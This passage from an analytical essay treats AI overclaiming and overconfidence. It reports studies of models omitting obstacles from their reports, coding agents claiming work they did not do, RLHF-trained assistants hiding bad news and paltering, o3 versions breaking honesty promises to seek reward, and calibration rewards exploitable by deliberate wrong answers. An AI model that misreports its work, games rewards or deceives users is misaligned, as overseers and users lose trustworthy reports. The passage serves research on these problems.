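Developers can also ask for the admission directly in a prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the behaviour in a section titled "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), relays OpenAI's description of the obstacles as *known*.

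If an instruction alone can make a model report an obstacle, the model already had the information it needed. As in the file reviews, the text it is working from includes a record of what happened, so a defect in self-knowledge is a poor explanation for these omissions. Such a defect could still explain why a model misjudges its answer to a hard question, where no such record exists.

The Codex result doesn't show that the models had been unwilling to admit the obstacles. Perhaps they treated a missing file as too minor to mention until the instructions said otherwise, much as some patients acknowledge a weak arm only when the doctor asks about it. The instructions may also have made the models review their work before reporting. Mowshowitz also relays that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary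 use than it did in these tests.

Agents that do more of the work can still misreport it. In the file-review test from *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), agents that could delegate reading to helper agents covered more files, but their reports were still misleading. Agents that overclaimed also missed planted defects almost twice as often as those that had opened every file.

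### Four ways of asking for a confidence figure

The wording of a request can change a model's stated confidence even if the request mentions no penalty. In *Resisting Correction*, Cataneo (2026) tested the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on 500 school maths problems. After the model answered a problem, Cataneo gave it a confidence figure, as an outside checker might, and used one of four wordings to ask how confident it was. The table shows the average reply when the supplied figure was low. These low figures averaged 27% for the pretrained model and 25% for the post-trained one.

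| Request | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Report the supplied figure | 27% | 25% |
| Explain the supplied figure, then report it | 27% | 42% |
| Choose the lower of two values | 90% | 25% |
| "How confident are you?" | no result given | 65% |

The post-trained model reported the supplied figure when told to, but when asked how confident it was, it gave answers that averaged 65% and were almost unrelated to that figure. Cataneo concludes that RLHF makes models ignore outside corrections in natural conversation.

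The experiment gives no result for the pretrained model on the conversational question, so it cannot show that post-training, let alone RLHF, caused the difference. It also tested only one small model on one kind of problem.

The experiment also measures how closely a model follows the figure it is given more than how well it judges its own answers. Each problem came with a low, a medium and a high figure in turn, so the figure carried no information about whether the answer was right. A model with good reason to trust its answer would have been right to ignore a supplied figure of 25%. The post-trained model was the better calibrated of the two, with a calibration error of 28 points compared with 65.

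Cataneo's results are still a reason for caution about prompt experiments, because the same model stated 25% or 65% confidence on the same problems depending on the request. A drop in stated confidence after a new instruction is evidence of self-knowledge only if the drop is larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

### Making errors cost points during training

Because penalties in prompts had so little effect, Mohamadi and colleagues built them into training. In their method, Reinforced Hesitation, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses a fixed number of points. They trained separate copies of a model, each with a different penalty. They used a version of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, the step that Bereket and Leskovec had found to cause overconfidence.

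The first experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 80,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model had to work out who was which from their statements. Without a penalty for wrong answers, it almost always answered and was wrong about 15% of the time. With a penalty of 1 point, it was wrong on only a few per cent of puzzles, and it abstained on about 10% of the easier ones and 60% of the harder ones.

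The copy trained with a 10-point penalty briefly became far too cautious. After about 80 training steps it was abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles, but by step 300 this had fallen to about 10%, while it still abstained on more than 95% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20 points, the model ended up abstaining on everything. A model trained with a large penalty can therefore learn to say "I don't know" before it learns when to say it, and it may never learn when.

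These puzzles are weak evidence of what the model knew before training. The harder ones contain visibly more complicated statements, with one "if" nested inside another. The researchers also cut off replies at a fixed length, which the untrained model exceeded on 90% of the harder puzzles. The model could have learned during training that complicated statements lead to lost points, without any initial sense of its own reliability.

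The second experiment trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 3,994 difficult competition maths problems and tested it on 2,538 others, with 16 attempts at each. All the copies first had brief ordinary training to learn the answer format. The table shows the results.

| Penalty in training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
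| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 point nearly halved the errors, cutting wrong answers by 5.2 percentage points and right answers by only 0.9. If the model had abstained at random, it would have lost nearly eight right answers for every error it avoided. This difference is strong evidence that the retrained model could recognise many of its mistakes.

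Higher penalties brought much smaller gains. Compared with the copy trained without a penalty, the copy trained with a 10-point penalty lost about three right answers for every error it avoided. That is still worthwhile if each error loses 10 points. But the copy trained with a 1-point penalty scored slightly better than the copies trained with 2- and 5-point penalties, even when the scoring deducted 2 or 5 points per error. The additional answers those two copies withheld would too often have been right, which suggests that the remaining errors were hard for the model to detect.

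Repeating a question after a model abstains also helps show whether it abstained on the right questions. The logic model trained with a 1-point penalty got 77.5% of puzzles right on the first attempt and abstained on 19.5%. When the researchers repeated the question up to 64 times until it answered, it got 92.5% right and abstained on 0.5%. About 79% of the answers it gave only after being asked again were right, compared with about 96% of those it gave on the first attempt. The model had abstained on puzzles where it was less reliable, though it could eventually solve most of them.

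These results don't show whether training revealed self-knowledge the models already had or created it. By the last training step, the maths models had received grades for about 300,000 attempts at fewer than 4,000 problems, so they had ample opportunity to learn what kinds of problem they get wrong. Testing whether the behaviour transfers to new material would help to distinguish the two explanations. A model trained on one set of medical exam questions showed the same trade-off on another set, on which none of the 11 prompted models had ever abstained. But both sets were medical, so the model could have carried over what it had learned about medical questions.

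### A model that barely responds to the stated penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single maths model with penalties that varied from problem to problem. Each prompt stated the penalty that was actually applied in training. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but the difference between no penalty and a 10-point penalty was only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 percentage points between the separately trained copies. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6 points, the average, did slightly better than the one whose prompts stated varying penalties.

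The separately trained copies started from the same model and learned to abstain selectively, so the information they needed was either already there or learnable. Even so, a model with a direct incentive to use the stated penalty hardly used it. A weak response to a penalty in a prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge, because the model may just be bad at converting a stated penalty into a threshold for answering.

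### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to have the model estimate how likely each of its answers is to be correct, and to reward it for accurate estimates. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Mehul Damani and colleagues, introduced the best-known example, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. The model then loses the square of the difference between that score and its stated probability.

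Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 90%, it loses (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, when it is right and 0.9², or 0.81, when it is wrong. The average loss is

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

If it states 60%, the average loss is

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

Stating 60% is better than stating any other figure. For a model with probability p of being right that states confidence c, the average loss works out as

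p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The first part depends only on how uncertain the answer is, so the model cannot reduce it by changing what it states. The second part is the penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when c equals p. Stating 90% when the probability is 60% adds 0.3², or 0.09, which raises the total from 0.24 to 0.33.

With the extra point for a right answer, an honest model earns p² on average, where p is the chance that its answer is right, so it always gains by finding a better answer. Tan and colleagues credit Damani's group with proving that this combination rewards both accuracy and honest confidence, and with being the first to successfully train a model for reasoning and calibration at the same time.

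A small change to the reward can make deliberately wrong answers score better than honest attempts. Suppose developers double the weight on the squared error to improve calibration. A model that has a 25% chance of being right, and states that confidence, then averages 0.25 − 2 × 0.1875, or about −0.13. It would score close to zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence near zero. The wrong answer scores better whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%.

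In their July 2026 analysis, Tan and colleagues set out three conditions that a reward must meet to prevent this. Higher stated confidence must earn more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong. Stating the true probability of being right must give the highest average reward. This average must also rise as the model becomes more likely to be right, so that the model never gains by making an answer worse. The squared error meets the third condition only if its weight is no greater than the reward for a right answer.

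Damani and colleagues had also tried rewards that models could exploit, but found no clear case of this happening. Tan and colleagues did find cases when they trained models on maths problems and on questions that require combining several documents. In one version, they removed two documents at random, so the model sometimes lacked the information it needed. Rewards that met the three conditions resisted this kind of exploitation.

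Even a reward that makes honesty optimal can push a model's errors in one direction. Squared error penalizes overstating and understating a 60% chance by 20 points equally. Under another scheme that Tan and colleagues tested, which meets all three conditions, the penalty is about 0.08 for the overstatement and about 0.04 for the understatement. A model that is unsure of its own probability should then err on the low side, and the models that Tan and colleagues trained tended to show the biases that such calculations predict. So if a retrained model sounds more modest, some of the modesty may come from the reward's uneven penalties.

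Mohamadi and colleagues compared Reinforced Hesitation with an RLCR-style model on the competition maths problems. They had the second model abstain whenever its stated confidence fell below the threshold for each penalty. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when they did, especially when the penalty was high. One possible reason is that the squared-error penalty is very small for small misjudgements near certainty. A model that states 95% when its true chance is 80% loses only about 0.02. If it answers because of that 95% when the penalty for an error is 10 points, it loses an average of 1.2 points.

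### What a decisive test would need

Researchers should measure a model's internal confidence before retraining it, so that they can tell whether retraining adds self-knowledge or only gets the model to report what it already had. They could use its output probabilities, or the agreement between several answers to the same question, and record how well these separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model's stated confidence improves after retraining until it separates them equally well, but no better, the model has probably learned to report a signal it already had. If stated confidence separates them much better, training has probably added something, although the first measurement may also have missed part of the signal.

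The researchers should ask the same questions before and after retraining, and have the retrained model rate both the original answers and its new ones. Otherwise a model that has become better at maths could look better at judging itself. They should also train a second copy for just as long on the same questions, but reward it only for right answers. Reinforced Hesitation includes such a comparison, using a copy trained without a penalty.

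Some of the questions should come from subjects left out of the retraining, because a model that has memorised which kinds of algebra problem it gets wrong can't use that on history questions. Transfer to those subjects is not conclusive by itself, since retraining might teach a general skill, such as treating a long and repetitive chain of reasoning as a bad sign. Transfer is much more persuasive if the internal signal was already present in the untrained subject.

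Finally, researchers need to check whether the model is just abstaining indiscriminately. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and then learns to abstain on 30. If it picks the 30 at random, it will give about 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones, so its answers will be no more reliable than before. If it gives 65 right answers and 5 wrong ones, it has abstained on most of the questions it would have missed. It makes fewer errors and says "I don't know" equally often in both cases, so researchers also have to count the right answers it loses, which is about 21 in the first case and 5 in the second.

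The AUROC figures in the table are made up to show how the results might look. In the third row, the model would also state lower confidence on every question.

| Effect of retraining | Internal, before | Stated, before | Stated after, trained subject | Stated after, new subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases self-knowledge | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Teaches self-knowledge | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
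| Only adds hedging | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Real results will often fall between these rows. For example, Hathidara's small model already had an internal signal that was better than its stated confidence, but it may also have learned during training to use the length of the attempt.

Varying the amount of retraining would help with such mixed cases. A few dozen graded answers can teach a model very little about which questions it gets wrong across a whole subject, but they might be enough to change how it reports a signal it already has. If nearly all the improvement in stated confidence came after so little training, and carried over to new subjects, the model probably already had the information. Slow improvement that took thousands of graded answers in each subject would suggest that the model had to learn it.

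## Is a trained preference for confident answers comparable to a motive?

A model that learned to sound sure because raters preferred it resembles a patient who denies his paralysis to avoid distress, in that the false report brings a benefit, or once did. That may not be enough for a motive, which might also require the false report to relieve distress, serve a goal, or keep out information that the patient or model has registered.

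Relief from distress is the motive that fits language models least well, because a trained disposition can explain overclaiming whether or not models feel anything. But people also have motives that don't involve relief from distress. A salesman who exaggerates to earn a commission has a motive even if the truth wouldn't upset him.

The salesman exaggerates because he expects it to bring in money, and he would stop if it started to lose him sales. A model would have a goal in this sense if it made confident claims because it expected them to achieve something, and changed them when that expectation changed. Having been rewarded for such claims in the past is not enough.

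For unawareness to be motivated, the patient or model must also leave information out of the report *because* it is unwelcome. Models often have internal signals that separate right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence does. This shows that models leave some information out of their reports, but not why. Information can be left out without any motive, as when Geschwind's police officer misnamed the objects in his left hand. A better test for motive is to compare how a model reports good and bad news of the same kind.

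Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, made this comparison in a simulated shop, where an AI assistant advised users who could see only the products' prices. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted, told it that the product lacked the feature, or didn't say either way. They tested a small open model, Llama 3 8B, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant claimed the product had the feature.

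| Information given to the assistant | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |

After RLHF, the assistant almost always passed on good news, but it passed on bad news only 25.8% of the time, down from 61.9%. A habit of saying yes could produce much of this pattern without the model reacting to bad news. But the information had some effect, since the model claimed the feature less often when told it was absent than when told nothing.

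### Reward that came in the past

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should not expect a trained system to seek reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a developer rewards an AI for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its routines for recognising rubbish and picking it up, and these routines need not involve any thought of reward. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their aim. De Font Reaulx likewise distinguishes reward as a signal that updates an agent from reward as the agent's goal.

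Applied to overclaiming, the objection is that raters' preferences explain how the model came to sound sure, but it is not now trying to satisfy them. The model is like a man who learned as a boy that confident answers pleased his teachers. At sixty he still gives them to people who would rather he admitted his doubts, but he does so out of habit, not to protect himself from anything.

The best reply is that some models do appear to seek reward. Training may favour a system that works out what its grader rewards, because it can earn more reward than one that follows fixed routines, particularly if what earns reward differs from task to task. Turner accepts that reward can become an agent's goal, but does not expect it to be the main one.

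*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, because simply telling a model what its grader rewarded might have made it suspect a test. One set of documents said that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

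An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. The developers' leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so a model that put their wishes first would have shown the reverse pattern.

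A habit that ignores expected reward would not produce this result, so the result is good evidence that reward can become something like a goal. It is only indirect evidence about overclaiming, because the task involved broken promises rather than stated confidence. Safety training might also have changed the result. Højmark and colleagues add that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another. Researchers could test overclaiming directly by training one copy of a model on documents that say graders reward admissions of doubt and another on documents that say graders penalise them, then comparing how confident the two copies sound.

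### Overconfidence that persuades other people

Ordinary human overconfidence may be a closer parallel than anosognosia, because it can benefit people without relieving any distress. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that conscious liars can give themselves away and must do extra mental work. People who believe their own false story avoid both problems, and may face less retribution if others find out. Overrating themselves also helps people display unwarranted confidence, which has social advantages. A person may retain the truth in unconscious memory while consciously believing something else.

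In *The evolutionary biology of self-deception, laughter, dreaming and depression*, Ramachandran (1996) used his anosognosic patients to argue for a different theory. He proposed that the left hemisphere explains away small discrepancies to keep a person's beliefs consistent. When a discrepancy becomes too large, a "devil's advocate" in the right hemisphere forces the person to reconsider those beliefs. A stroke that disables the devil's advocate would leave the patient explaining away the paralyzed arm.

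Ramachandran argues that self-deception serves to keep a person's beliefs stable, which requires no audience, whereas Trivers argues that it helps to convince other people, so it should increase when there is someone to convince. Anosognosia fits Ramachandran's theory better, since a patient who claims to be clapping with a paralysed arm convinces nobody.

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested Trivers's prediction on healthy people. In the main experiment, 288 participants took an intelligence test in groups of four. The researchers then told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, playing employers, that they had done well. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group. The researchers rewarded accurate estimates, so participants had no reason to exaggerate.

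Participants who expected to persuade an employer put their chance of placing in the top two of four at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the others. The true average was 50%. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant without one participant who had answered 5%. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

To test whether confidence helped persuade employers, the researchers gave participants sometimes misleading feedback, which made some more confident than others who had done equally well. For each extra percentage point of confidence, employers' estimates of the participant's chance rose by about 0.3 points. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people became more overconfident when they expected to persuade others, and that this made them more persuasive. When participants could learn how they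 had done, they searched in ways more likely to bring good news.

RLHF puts a language model in a similar position to these participants, because the model can get more reward by convincing a judge who cannot fully check its claims. But the participants became more confident after hearing about a prize they could still win, so their overconfidence was a response to a goal. A released model may be overconfident only because of rewards it received in training. That would be closer to the evolutionary part of Trivers's theory, in which past selection favoured people who overrated themselves, whether or not they knew why.

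On Trivers's theory, people benefit from believing their own exaggerations because their manner might otherwise reveal that they are exaggerating. A language model's written answer also differs from human speech in that it has no facial expression or tone of voice to reveal this. If raters see only the answer, training that rewards confident wording need not distort the model's internal confidence.

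### Indifference to the truth

DeVilling calls a model that speaks confidently regardless of its evidence a "polite liar", but argues that it is really bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true as long as it makes the right impression. DeVilling argues that RLHF produces bullshit because it rewards the impression an answer makes rather than the evidence behind it.

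An indifferent model has information about its reliability, but its answers do not depend on that information. Indifference therefore differs from a self-knowledge defect, in which the information is missing, and from denial, in which it is hidden.

Evidence that models have some internal confidence therefore does not refute DeVilling's argument. In one of the essay's examples, a model is 60% confident about when the steam engine was invented but states without qualification that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical one in 1712. Its wording could be misleading even if its internal confidence were perfectly calibrated. Evidence that a model's claims depend on its internal confidence would count against indifference.

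DeVilling presents no data on whether models are indifferent to the truth, but Liang and colleagues measured this with a "Bullshit Index". They estimated a model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, then calculated the correlation between those beliefs and its explicit claims. The index is 1 minus the absolute value of that correlation. A sincere model scores near 0, as does one that consistently lies, while a model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores near 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, and the researchers concluded that the model had become "uncommitted" to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

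However, the index can rise even if a model's claims still depend entirely on its beliefs. Suppose a model's internal probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and it says yes whenever the probability is above 50%. The correlation is 0.87, so the index is 0.13. If training lowers the threshold to 10%, the correlation falls to 0.52 and the index rises to 0.48. This increase is larger than the one the researchers measured, but the model has not become indifferent. It now needs much stronger evidence before it gives bad news, like the man in the earlier illustration who would not accept his paralysis until the odds reached 99 to 1.

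The shop results fit partial indifference at most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between what the researchers told the assistant and what it claimed fell from 0.575 to 0.269, so the information still affected its claims, but less than before. RLHF also increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. Leaving out the risks looks more like concealment than indifference. But a language model identified the paltering, and when people did the same task, they agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance.

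A model may also have no settled belief to be indifferent to. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, gave a model two-step questions, then supplied the answer to the first step. This should have made the questions easier, but the model's confidence fell in 31% of cases. They measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, so chance may explain some of these falls. Still, if a model's internal confidence changes this easily, a mismatch between that confidence and its words does not always mean that it is ignoring what it believes.

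### How a disposition can produce a defect

AI overclaiming, like anosognosia, can be explained by a combination of a deficit and something like a motive. In this explanation, training rewards confident reports, which weakens the link between a model's internal confidence and the confidence it states.

Suppose a model at first gives 90% confidence when its internal signal is strong and 60% when that signal is weak. If raters prefer answers with 90% confidence, whether or not they are right, training strengthens whatever leads the model to give 90% and weakens whatever lets a weak signal lower the figure. Eventually the model gives 90% every time, and the signal is still present but no longer affects the output.

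The model's overconfidence began as a trained preference for confident answers, but it now behaves like a defect. If a user asks for more caution, the model may state 70% confidence instead of 90%, but it will lower the figure for right and wrong answers alike. Removing the reward for confidence would not by itself make the model more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

The shop experiment fits this account, because the assistant's claims depended fairly strongly on its information before RLHF and much less afterwards. Leng and colleagues' experiment also fits, but less clearly, because their model's stated confidence was already nearly useless for separating right answers from wrong ones before they trained it, so training could not make it much less informative.

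Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components inside small models that inflate stated confidence. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence and replaced its answer with the right one. In some cases the model then stated much lower confidence, and they traced which components caused the difference. In each of two models, these components were largely the same across three sets of questions. On one set, changing the activity of ten of them cut calibration error from 49 points to 11 in one model and from 57 points to 2 in the other.

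This is good evidence that particular components raise stated confidence. It is weaker evidence for a broken link, because lowering confidence on every question would also reduce calibration error. Both models had already been through post-training, so the experiment cannot show whether RLHF caused the problem.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about RLHF, arguing that it creates the link between a model's internal signals of uncertainty and its words. It bases this on a language model trained on classical Chinese, which had such signals but never spontaneously put them into words. The training text contained expressions of doubt, but the model learned them only as patterns of language. Other models give poor percentage estimates of their confidence before post-training, which supports this view.

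Both views may be right about different kinds of report. Before RLHF, the shop assistant mostly repeated what the researchers had told it about a product, so training could weaken an existing link between what it was told and what it said. A model that has only been pretrained may never have learned to express its internal confidence as a percentage. In that case, its inflated figures need another explanation, even if RLHF later makes them worse.

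### Predictions and remedies

The explanations predict different results when researchers change what a model is told, what it expects to gain, or how they train it.

| Explanation | Prediction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge defect | Internal signals do not separate right answers from wrong ones, and new incentives alone do not help | Give the model feedback on its errors or ways to check its work |
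| Habit of sounding sure | Confidence stays high whatever the model expects to gain, but changes with retraining | Reward accurate confidence |
| Reward as a goal | Confidence changes with what the model believes its grader wants | Improve the grader, and test the model when it does not expect grading |
| Indifference to truth | Claims do not depend on internal confidence | Reward wording that matches the evidence |
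| Mixed account | A request for caution lowers confidence about equally for right and wrong answers | Remove the reward for confidence, then retrain the link |

DeVilling proposes to remedy indifference by comparing how confident an answer sounds with how well the evidence supports it. The ratio of confidence to evidence should be close to 1, and a much higher ratio would indicate overclaiming. DeVilling acknowledges that nobody can yet measure the strength of the evidence reliably, so developers could not use the ratio as a reward today.

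Training confidence directly is more practical. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence correlated with accuracy at only 0.04 before special training. After training, the correlation was 0.73 when confidence was measured with a probe of the models' internal activity rather than taken from their answers. This shows that training can produce a good internal estimate, but not that the models can express it in their answers.

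Other studies trained models directly on how they report confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, researchers had a small model answer each training question ten times, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many answers were right. The planned version failed, but a version trained without one of the data filters worked well on new questions. The paper cautions that this does not show a change in the model's underlying self-knowledge, though repairing the link between self-knowledge and report would not require such a change. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* found that the effect of such training on stated confidence varied with the model's reasoning on each question, which suggests that the model had learned more than a cautious style.

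Another option is to reward a model for matching its expressed uncertainty to its internal uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models improved on a measure of self-assessment throughout this kind of training. The method directly targets the weak link between internal and expressed uncertainty, but a model whose internal confidence is wrong would only learn to express that mistaken confidence faithfully.

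Rewarding a model for honest reports is least reliable if the model's goal is reward itself. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend can behave identically in training. A reward-seeking model could learn to admit its limits when it predicts that a grader will check, and go on overclaiming otherwise.
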